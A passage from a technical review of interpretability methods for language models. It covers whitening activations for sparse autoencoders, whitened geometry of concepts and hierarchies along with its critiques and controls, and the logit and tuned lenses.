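| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

With ReLU SAEs, whitening improved all three concept measures and worsened both reconstruction measures. The share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover rose from 2.0% to 4.6%, which appears as only a small drop in splice score. With Top-K SAEs, this share rose from 1.0% to 3.2%. Sparse probing improved as much with Top-K SAEs as with ReLU SAEs, but SCR and TPP did not change significantly with Top-K.

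The Top-K result on sparse probing is the most convincing of these. A Top-K SAE fixes the number of active features in advance, so whitening could not have raised the score by changing that number. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse probing scores usually fall in a narrow range across SAE designs, which makes a gain of more than five points unusually large.

The ReLU gains on SCR and TPP are harder to interpret. A ReLU SAE's penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, and whitening changes the scale of the inputs, so the same penalty strength can leave a different number of features active. Sarawatula and Klindt don't report that number. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their measures depend strongly on sparsity, and that TPP tends to favour SAEs with more than 400 active features. Part of the gain could therefore come from a change in sparsity. Even with whitening, the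 ReLU SAEs scored lower than Top-K SAEs did without it (0.271 against 0.311 on SCR, and 0.098 against 0.141 on TPP).

None of the three concept measures involves running the rest of the language model. SCR and TPP apply their probes to the activations after removing features, and add the SAE's original reconstruction error back first so that poor reconstruction does not lower the score. These scores therefore support claims about what information the features contain, but are weak evidence that the model uses it. TPP can be high even when the model has not learned to use any information. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B and got higher TPP scores than on the trained model, although they caution against comparing the measure across models. Of the five measures, only the splice score tests the model's behaviour, and whitening made it worse.

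### The same SAE without whitening

An ordinary SAE on the original activations can do everything that a whitened SAE does. The whitened SAE computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_e D(x-\mu) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = D^{-1}(W_d f + b_d) + \mu,$$

where $\sigma$ is either ReLU or Top-K. Multiplying out gives $f = \sigma(W'_e x + b'_e)$ and $\hat x = W'_d f + b'_d$, with

$$W'_e = W_e D, \qquad b'_e = b_e - W_e D\mu, \qquad W'_d = D^{-1}W_d, \qquad b'_d = D^{-1}b_d + \mu .$$

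After training, the analyst can fold the whitening into the SAE's weights and no longer has to apply it separately. The result is an ordinary SAE with the same features, feature values and reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a simpler rescaling. They divide all activations by one constant, chosen so that the mean squared length is 1, and fold the constant into the SAE afterwards.

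Conversely, any ordinary SAE has a whitened counterpart, so whitening doesn't let an SAE represent features that an ordinary one could not. Because Sarawatula and Klindt compute the error after mapping back, whitening also doesn't change how well any given SAE reconstructs. It can, however, change which SAE training produces, in at least three ways.

The first is through the sparsity penalty. Making feature values tiny and feature directions very long would evade the penalty, so training usually holds each feature direction at length 1. After whitening, that length is measured in the whitened space. In the two-direction example, a feature along the first axis then has length 2 in the original space, and one along the second has length 0.1. Contributing one standard deviation therefore takes a feature value of 1 in either direction and incurs the same penalty, whereas without whitening it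 would take values of 2 and 0.1. Reconstructing a deviation of one standard deviation still removes 4 from the squared error in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Per unit of penalty, reconstructing the first direction thus removes 20 times as much error as reconstructing the second without whitening, and 400 times as much with it. So for a ReLU SAE trained this way, the penalty discourages representing low-variance directions even more strongly after whitening.

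Fixed lengths have the opposite effect in a Top-K SAE, which has no such penalty but keeps only the largest feature values. Suppose one feature contributes 2 along the first axis and another contributes 0.3 along the second. In the whitened space their values are 1 and 3, so an SAE that can keep only one of them keeps the second. Dropping the first adds 4 to the squared error in the original space, while dropping the second would add only 0.09. This mismatch between how the SAE selects features and how the researcher measures its error may partly explain why whitened Top-K SAEs reconstruct less well.

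Whitening also changes how the SAE trains. With plain gradient descent and $\varepsilon$ ignored, a training step on the whitened SAE is equivalent to an ordinary step on the folded SAE with the encoder's update multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$ and the decoder's by $\Sigma$. In the example, the encoder's updates are multiplied by $1/4$ and 100 in the two directions, and the decoder's by 4 and 0.01. The encoder's weights therefore change much faster along low-variance directions, while the decoder's change more slowly. This would help feature values reflect concepts that the activations encode with little variance, which is what sparse probing measures. In practice, researchers train SAEs with Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the real difference will not follow these factors exactly.

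All of this changes if the researcher computes the error in the whitened space. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\lVert D(x-\hat x)\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{\lambda_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the original-space error along eigenvector $i$. The trained SAE still folds into an ordinary one, but it is now the answer to a different problem. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, each of the 2,304 directions makes up about 0.04% of the total variance to explain, however small its original variance was. The constant $\varepsilon$ is no longer a mere numerical safeguard, because it limits the weight on the smallest directions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a direction of variance 0.01 gets a weight of 50 instead of 100. Anyone who uses this version should report $\varepsilon$ and check whether the features survive a change in it.

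### Better features or misplaced capacity

Sarawatula and Klindt argue that whitening makes the right features easier to find. The classical reason is clearest when there are as many features as dimensions. Suppose the centred activations are $As$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and the feature values $s$ are uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance is then $AA^\top$, and whitening gives

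$$(DA)(DA)^\top = D\,\Sigma\,D^\top = I .$$

The whitened feature directions are therefore perpendicular, and finding them only requires finding the right rotation. Sarawatula and Klindt illustrate the benefit by simulating two sparse features mixed in two dimensions and trying about a million pairs of candidate directions. The pairs that gave the sparsest description were the true ones after whitening, but often not before.

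But an SAE learns far more features than there are dimensions. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the equation above can still hold, but the directions can't all be perpendicular. The simulation therefore makes it plausible that whitening helps an SAE, but doesn't show that it brings the SAE's features closer to the model's own. Sarawatula and Klindt leave the high-dimensional analysis to future work.

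They also suggest that the reconstructions may be weaker because the SAE uses features on directions that hold only noise. Their error still weights directions by variance, so this would have to happen through the selection of features or the optimisation. Their averages are compatible with this explanation. With whitening, the variance that the SAEs left unexplained grew by only about a quarter, but the share of the loss they failed to recover more than doubled for ReLU and more than tripled for Top-K. The whitened SAEs apparently lost information that was more important to the model than its variance suggests. This is weak evidence, because the loss need not grow in proportion to the reconstruction error.

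The improvement in sparse probing can't settle the question, because how well a feature predicts a label is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Removing a feature changes the output by approximately the feature's value times the output's sensitivity to it. The average of that product is the product of the two averages plus the covariance between value and sensitivity, which is large if the output is especially sensitive on the inputs where the feature is active. A probe can capture at most the product of the averages. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimates both terms in four models. The covariance made up a median of 27% to 51% of their combined size, and including it reversed the sign of the predicted effect in 4% to 26% of cases.

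Variance is also a poor guide to importance. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took the direction with the most variance before layer 10 of GPT-2 small and replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every position except the first. The output barely changed, and any of the other 29 leading principal components had a larger effect. Yet an ordinary SAE had learned a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from this direction. Whitening would reduce the influence of such a direction, but it would also enlarge any low-variance direction that has just as little effect, because the covariance matrix contains no information about how later layers use the activation.

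If a single direction causes most of the problem, the researcher can treat only that direction. Delisle and Tan remove the activation's projection onto the first principal component, train the SAE on what remains and add the projection back to the reconstruction. In the models where that direction dominates, this "bypass" reduced the damage from splicing in the SAE by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

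The bypass also made the most important features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan rank features by how much the loss rises when they remove each one from the reconstruction. Without the bypass, more than 40 of the top 50 features in five models had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The SAEs were rebuilding the dominant direction from several features that each pointed partly elsewhere, with the unwanted parts cancelling. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation, so it looks important even though it arose by chance in that training run. Across the affected models, the bypass raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

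The first principal component holds 93% of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-160M and 78% in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in the whitening experiment. Some of whitening's benefit may therefore come from shrinking that one direction, and comparing whitening with a bypass would show how much. The analyst should also check which tokens go into the covariance matrix. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%.

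### Scaling by downstream effect

A more direct solution is to rescale each direction by how much it affects later layers. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) do this in two stages. The first stage whitens the activations and drops directions with almost no variance.

The second stage brings in the next layer. For each input $x$, they compute the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of slopes that describes how each feature in the next layer responds to a small change in each whitened coordinate. They then average over $n$ inputs:

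$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x) = V^\top S^2 V .$$

The rows of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $M$ and also the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the corresponding singular values, up to a constant factor. Bushnaq and colleagues rotate the whitened activation $z$ by $V$, drop directions with a singular value near zero and multiply each remaining direction by its singular value, which gives the new coordinates $u = SVz$. Because the procedure needs the next layer's features, they start at the last layer, where they use principal components without rescaling, and work backwards.

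The scaling has a useful interpretation. For a small error $\delta$ in the whitened activation,

$$\lVert SV\delta\rVert^2 = \delta^\top M\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 ,$$

so the squared error in the new coordinates approximates the average squared change that it causes in the next layer. Take the directions with variances 4 and 0.01 again, and suppose the next layer responds to them with slopes of 0.01 and 100. A change of one standard deviation then moves the next layer by 0.02 in the first direction and by 10 in the second. These become the scaling factors, and the direction with less variance now counts for far more. *IMPACT* (2025) follows a related principle. It proves that the best directions for minimising an importance-weighted reconstruction error are the leading eigenvectors of an importance-weighted covariance matrix.

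Bushnaq and colleagues compared their basis with plain principal components, first on small networks where they could check the result. For one task, addition modulo 113, they trained five one-layer transformers. They manually inspected the layer between attention and the MLP and counted about 14 principal components that seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 directions in the new basis. The new directions were no easier to interpret. The researchers also counted how many connections between features in adjacent layers they needed to keep 99.9% accuracy. The new basis needed fewer connections than principal components did across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

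On CIFAR-10, they used simple networks with two hidden layers and about 47% accuracy. The new basis needed fewer connections at every layer in all five networks. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, whereas principal components had spread it over several. To test this interpretation, the researchers set the activation along that direction to its average for the correct category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction as described, since changing an unused direction would have had no effect.

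The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others were hard to interpret. Principal components gave very similar results. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis was only slightly and inconsistently better. Its advantage was clearer in TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, but even an improvement that large in GPT-2 small would not have been enough for the detailed analysis they wanted to do.

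Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem is the assumption that there are no more features than dimensions. If a language model stores its features in superposition, no rotation and rescaling can give each one its own coordinate. Their result is therefore weak evidence against scaling by downstream effect itself. It suggests combining this scaling with a method that allows more features than dimensions, such as an SAE.

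### Training SAEs on the model's output

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of a perturbation on a model's loss can vary up to a thousandfold with its direction. An SAE trained on squared error treats all these directions alike. Their gradient SAE is a Top-K SAE that takes the difference into account when choosing which features to keep. If $a_i$ is the encoder's output for feature $i$ and $g_i$ is the slope of the loss along its feature direction, the SAE keeps the $k$ features with the largest

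$$a_i + \beta\, a_i\,\lvert g_i\rvert ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the slope matters. Training still minimises the ordinary reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, splicing in these SAEs raised the loss slightly less than splicing in ordinary Top-K SAEs. Adding their feature directions to the activation also increased the probability of the associated words more than five times as much on average.

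Unlike whitening, this change can't be folded into an ordinary SAE. The slope depends on the rest of the model and on the correct next token, so the activation alone doesn't determine which features are active. This matters to an analyst who wants to know what information the activation holds.

Braun and colleagues go further and drop the reconstruction error. They splice the SAE into the model during training and minimise a sparsity penalty plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active features per token, compared with 69.4 for an ordinary SAE that caused the same increase in the model's loss when spliced in.

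With end-to-end SAEs, however, the activations in later layers were much further from their original values than with an ordinary SAE, so the model was apparently computing similar outputs in a different way. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds also learned quite different features. Their reconstructions were much too short as well. At layer 10 they averaged about 15% of the original length, excluding the first token. LayerNorm rescales its input, so most of this shrinkage doesn't affect later layers. A good splice score for an end-to-end SAE is therefore weak evidence that its features are the ones the original model uses.

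To keep the model closer to its normal route, Braun and colleagues added the squared error at every later layer to the training objective:

$$\mathrm{KL} + \phi\lVert f\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat h_k - h_k\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, $h_k$ and $\hat h_k$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the penalties. This version needed 36.8 active features, still about half as many as the ordinary SAE, and splicing it into the model raised the loss slightly less. Its features were similar across seeds and, by an automated measure, at least as interpretable as the ordinary SAE's. At later layers the activations were nearly as close to the originals as with the ordinary SAE. This version is a better starting point for finding features that affect the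 model's output than either whitening or the pure end-to-end objective, although training took two to three and a half times as long.

Training an ordinary SAE and switching objectives near the end takes less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) used a combination of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE by 20% to 50%, about as much as end-to-end training from the start. The features may not have changed much, however, because a rank-2 correction to the finished SAE captured more than half of the improvement. That suggests that ordinary SAEs make a simple, shared error that accounts for much of the added loss.

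Among the concept measures, sparse probing improved in ReLU SAEs but SCR got worse. Whitening had improved both but lowered the splice score. So no two of these three scores can substitute for the third, and an analyst comparing rescalings has to report all three at matched sparsity.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest, for future work, combining the two approaches by keeping the whitened inputs but training on the model's final loss after mapping back. Folding the whitening into the SAE's weights gives an ordinary SAE, so Karvonen's short fine-tuning would be an easy way to try this. The analyst could fine-tune the folded SAE in the original space and check whether the splice score recovers without losing the gain in sparse probing.

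## Comparing concepts by angle after whitening

Whitening changes angles, so comparing concepts by angle requires a reason for choosing one set of coordinates over another. One influential proposal bases this choice on how concepts vary in language, which leads it to whiten the vectors a model uses to score possible next words.

### The causal inner product

To make a prediction, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation $\lambda(x)$, computed from the context $x$, with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. These word vectors, which are the rows of the output matrix, are readouts of the final activation, so the angles between them are as arbitrary as those between the keys in attention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park,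 Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes from this that training gives no obvious reason to trust the ordinary angles between word vectors.

Park and colleagues use relationships between concepts in language to choose an inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. They call two concepts "causally separable" if either can change while the other stays fixed. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female, so language and gender are causally separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't undergo both changes. A causal inner product is one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

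The requirement comes from steering. Let $\gamma_W$ be the difference between two word vectors that differ only in concept $W$, such as "queen" minus "king". Let $\lambda_W$ be a vector that changes $W$ and no separable concept when a researcher adds it to the activation. Adding $\lambda_W$ shifts the log-odds between two words by its dot product with the difference between their vectors. A separable concept $Z$ stays put only if

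$$\lambda_W^\top \gamma_Z = 0 .$$

Suppose a symmetric matrix $M$ defines an inner product $u^\top M v$ under which separable concepts are perpendicular. Then $(M\gamma_W)^\top\gamma_Z = 0$, so $M\gamma_W$ meets the condition on $\lambda_W$. If there are enough separable concepts, only one direction meets this condition, so $M$ converts a difference between output words into the matching change of context. After the transform, the two have the same representation.

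To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that learning one concept's value for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about a separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French doesn't help much in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, $\lambda_W^\top\Sigma\lambda_Z = 0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Substituting $\lambda_W = M\gamma_W$ and $\lambda_Z = M\gamma_Z$ gives $\gamma_W^\top M\Sigma M\gamma_Z = 0$, and choosing $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ turns this into the orthogonality condition. Other choices would also work, because the assumptions leave $d$ numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

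With this choice, the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product between whitened word vectors,

$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is their mean. This differs from whitening by principal components only by a rotation, so it gives the same angles. The activations get the opposite treatment, $\Sigma^{1/2}\lambda(x)$.

Suppose the vectors are $(-3,-1)$ for "king", $(-1,1)$ for "queen", $(1,-1)$ for "roi" and $(3,1)$ for "reine". The language difference is $(4,0)$ and the gender difference is $(2,2)$, with a cosine of 0.71. Adding the gender difference to the activation would therefore also make French more likely. The covariance matrix of the four vectors is

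$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result, $(0,2)$, has a dot product of zero with the language difference, so adding it changes gender alone.

Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in one pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular after whitening, except for related groups such as verb forms. Adding $\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$ for male-to-female to the activation after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In similar contexts, adding it left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

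### Hierarchies and polytopes

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". Adding the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to an activation should make animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word and, if the researcher chooses the origin suitably, a dot product of zero with every other word. The size of that dot product also gives the vector a length. From these requirements they prove that

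$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \big(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}\big).$$

The vector for mammal is then the vector for animal plus a perpendicular vector that specifies the kind of animal. The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, in this case a tetrahedron.

To check this, they took more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and estimated their vectors in models including Gemma-2B. When they fitted a concept's vector to 70% of its words, the remaining words had projections close to the predicted value, while random words had projections near zero. They also calculated the effect of steering by adding the plant-to-animal direction. This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06. The second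 change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so many individual pairs did shift, but their shifts largely cancelled.

### The same geometry in nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), ran the original code on material that should not have produced this geometry. They grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. In the plot for sadness, the joy words spread around zero, although one might expect an opposite emotion to have negative values. They also made up five categories of about 100 unrelated things each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories looked just as perpendicular as the animal categories and also formed polytopes. When they replaced Gemma's output matrix with a random, untrained one, the animal categories still showed both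 patterns.

They explain that if a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular and equally long, provided they are linearly independent. (Subtracting the mean first leaves a small negative cosine between the vectors, which approaches zero as the vocabulary grows.) Any hierarchy someone invents over those words will then satisfy the theorem.

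Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, $a$ to $f$, in six dimensions. They declare that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs" and the others are "rubes", and that among the bleggs, $a$ is a "lant", $b$ a "nant" and $c$ a "blip". Write $e_a, \dots, e_f$ for the whitened vectors, scaled to length 1. Under the original definitions,

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac13(e_a+e_b+e_c), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = e_a ,$$

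$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}^\top(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac39 = 0 .$$

The made-up hierarchy passes the test exactly, although it is unrelated to the tokens' meanings or to how the model uses them.

Gemma-2B has only 2,048 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so whitening can't make all its word vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.02 here. Made-up hierarchies should therefore still satisfy the theorem approximately.

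Whitening produces cosines of about this size even if the original vectors are not random. Draw two words independently from the vocabulary. Their whitened vectors $g$ and $g'$ have mean zero and the identity as covariance, so

$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[(g^\top g')^2\big]}{\mathbb E\lVert g\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert g'\rVert^2} = \frac{d}{d^2} = \frac1d .$$

If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt d$, whatever the geometry was before whitening, so a right angle between two whitened concepts needs no special explanation. Large departures from a right angle are more informative.

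The polytopes are even less surprising. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few category vectors will almost never line up this way, and a random vector will almost never fall inside the shape they form.

### What survives the critique

The plots are poor evidence for either side. A commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues pointed out that every mammal word also counts as an animal word in WordNet, so the same words helped determine both axes of the original plot. Those words would land in the corner for "mammal and animal" whatever the model had learned, and the same is true of the nonsense categories. The original code also appears to use the part of the mammal vector perpendicular to the animal vector as the vertical axis, which builds a right angle into the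 plot.

Park replied that the emotion plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. Using the critics' word lists, Park obtained a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the size expected from random directions. So the two concepts are somewhat similar after whitening, perhaps because both are emotions. The theory also assigns zero to every word outside the category, so it doesn't predict negative values for joy words on the sadness vector. Still, an analyst can't conclude that two nearly perpendicular concepts are unrelated in meaning, and steering away from sadness doesn't necessarily steer toward joy.

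Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a revised version of the work on hierarchies added several. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moves the cosine between $\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ far from zero. This result rules out the simplest version of the critique. If the child and parent vectors were merely perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be −0.71, because the parent vector appears in the difference with a minus sign.

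It doesn't rule out the explanation in the blegg example, where the child's words are also the parent's words. The revised work tests this by shuffling the word vectors among the words while keeping the categories. The child-parent cosines stay near zero, so nesting alone is enough to produce the pattern. The researchers then break the nesting by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines stay near zero with the real word vectors but move to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

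That difference is good evidence that real categories have something in common beyond shared membership lists, but it is weaker evidence that the angles are exactly 90 degrees. Suppose the shuffled vectors are all perpendicular and equally long, and a category's vector is the average of its sampled words. Subtracting the parent vector from the child vector then also subtracts the parent's sampling error, and the child's sample shares too few words with the parent's to cancel it. For a child half the size of its parent, the expected cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector is about −0.24, close to the reported value. In a real category, the words share a component that either sample can recover, so the sampling error matters less.

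The critics' tests don't address several of the original results. When the word vectors were shuffled, held-out words no longer projected onto their concept's vector, so that result depends on the real word vectors. Related concepts such as mammal and bird had substantial cosines in Gemma-2B, but these also disappeared after shuffling. Golechha and colleagues didn't repeat the steering experiments either. But steering at the final layer is a limited test, because the change in log-odds is a dot product between the added vector and the word vectors, whatever the context. It shows the effect such a vector would have through the output matrix, but not whether the earlier layers ever produce one.

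The method is also limited to concepts that single tokens can express. Golechha and colleagues therefore see no clear way to apply it to sycophancy or truthfulness, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* raises the same objection for names such as "Babe Ruth". The method applies only to the final layer, so the causal inner product doesn't justify whitening activations from a middle layer and comparing angles there.

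### Later tests

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a different reason for caution. They found that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text more often than chance, and that this excess falls roughly exponentially as their distance in WordNet grows. From this alone they derived the geometry of word2vec, an older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence. Their derivation predicts that the leading principal components separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish.

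They checked the prediction on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The leading components of Gemma 2B's whitened word vectors matched it much better than they did with shuffled labels, and the conclusions were similar without whitening. The hierarchical structure is therefore real and was not created by whitening. However, vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve also had child-parent cosines near zero, even with separate samples of words for each concept. A model could thus acquire this geometry from word statistics without any mechanism that handles hierarchies. Of the three claims a researcher can make about a feature, the angles support the claim that it is present but not the claim that the model uses it.

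In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used the inner product to carry a concept's direction from one language to another. They whitened each language's space with the covariance of its word vectors, rotated one space onto the other and reversed the whitening. As a control, they used fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Over 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the fake covariance beat it in 51.0%. Neither helped much, as the average gain in cosine was about 0.001.

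This well-designed control is a weaker test of the causal inner product than it appears. Acharya and colleagues describe concept vectors taken from activations, but their formula multiplies these by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the rule for word vectors, instead of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. Another of their results fits the original theory quite well. Concept directions in the activations lay mostly along directions in which the word vectors have low variance, while differences between word vectors lay mostly along high-variance directions. We would expect this contrast from the relation $\lambda_W = \Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$, because multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the high-variance directions most.

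### A false positive that survived twenty runs

Even when the transform is sound, the choice of prompts can produce a difference that looks robust. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun (2026) studied three kinds of faulty output from GPT-2-small: text that drifts after a vague prompt, text that follows the wrong sense of an ambiguous prompt, and text about things the model has no information about. Before whitening, the final-layer activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with typical cosines of 0.993 to the nearest cluster centre. Korun whitened them using 256 principal components, grouped a reference set into 40 clusters, and used entropy to measure how evenly each activation's similarity was spread over the clusters.

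With 15 prompts per group, the whitened entropy differed significantly between groups in 90% of 20 runs. With 30 prompts per group, this fell to 5%, the rate expected by chance at Korun's significance threshold. The 20 runs used different random seeds to generate text but the same prompts, so their agreement was not evidence that other prompts would give the same result. Korun traced the false positive to the 16 leading principal components, which accounted for 98% of the variance.

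One whitened measure did better in the larger set. The highest cosine with any cluster centre was greater for wrong-sense text than for unknown subjects in all 20 runs, and the difference was significant in 8 of them after correction for multiple comparisons. But these runs also share the same prompts, so the result needs to be tested on new prompts.

### Controls for angles after whitening

The same transform and estimation code should process the real data and every control. Each control below removes a different possible source of the geometry.

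| Control | What stays the same | If the geometry persists |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels, so that each word gets another word's vector | Vectors, category sizes and nesting | The real pairing of words with vectors isn't needed |
| Build nonsense categories from the same pool of words | Vectors, type of word, sizes and nesting | The meaning of the categories isn't needed |
| Use an untrained output matrix | Dimensions and categories | Training isn't needed |
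| Whiten with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors | The amounts of stretching | The particular directions stretched don't matter |

The analyst has to compute a new covariance matrix for the untrained weights, since the trained model's matrix would not whiten them. In the nonsense hierarchies, each child's words should also belong to its parent, as in the real hierarchy. The analyst should run the shuffled and nonsense controls twice, once with this nesting and once with separate samples of words for each concept, because nesting alone can produce right angles.

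In a study based on prompts, the analyst should shuffle the group labels of whole prompts rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same prompt resemble each other. Repeating the analysis with new random seeds is not a substitute for testing it on new prompts. If the claim is about ambiguous prompts in general, the test set must include ambiguous prompts that weren't used to choose the measure.

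## Bringing layers or models into a shared space

Whitening depends only on the statistics of one set of vectors. A researcher comparing two layers or two models instead fits a map from one set of activations to another. That map reflects the objective it was fitted to, which may not match what the first layer contains.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the model's final step, normalising the activation and multiplying it by the output matrix $W_U$, and applies it to the activation of an earlier layer $\ell$:

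$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. Using the lens is equivalent to setting the later layers' contributions to zero. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions move fairly steadily toward the final one, so researchers have used them to follow how a prediction forms.

The logit lens works only if layer $\ell$ stores information in the same coordinates as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that several models don't meet this condition. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability. Averaged over many texts, its token probabilities differed from the model's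 final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By the same measure, Pythia-160M differs from the larger Pythia-12B by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the change of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and fit both by minimising the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the decoded one. Training starts from the identity and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family they tested. Lenses fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned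 from it, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the coordinates very little.

### How a fitted lens can skip ahead

A model might complete the prompt "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the" by working out "Japan" in a middle layer and "yen" only several layers later. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so the best lens for the middle layer would decode "Japan" as "yen" in a prompt about currency. An analyst reading the result would wrongly conclude that the model had already worked out the answer by that layer.

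Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens on the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so that training does not reward the lens for adding information that the model lacks. The lens can still add information that the model computes in a later layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports this criticism of the tuned lens: on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concepts.

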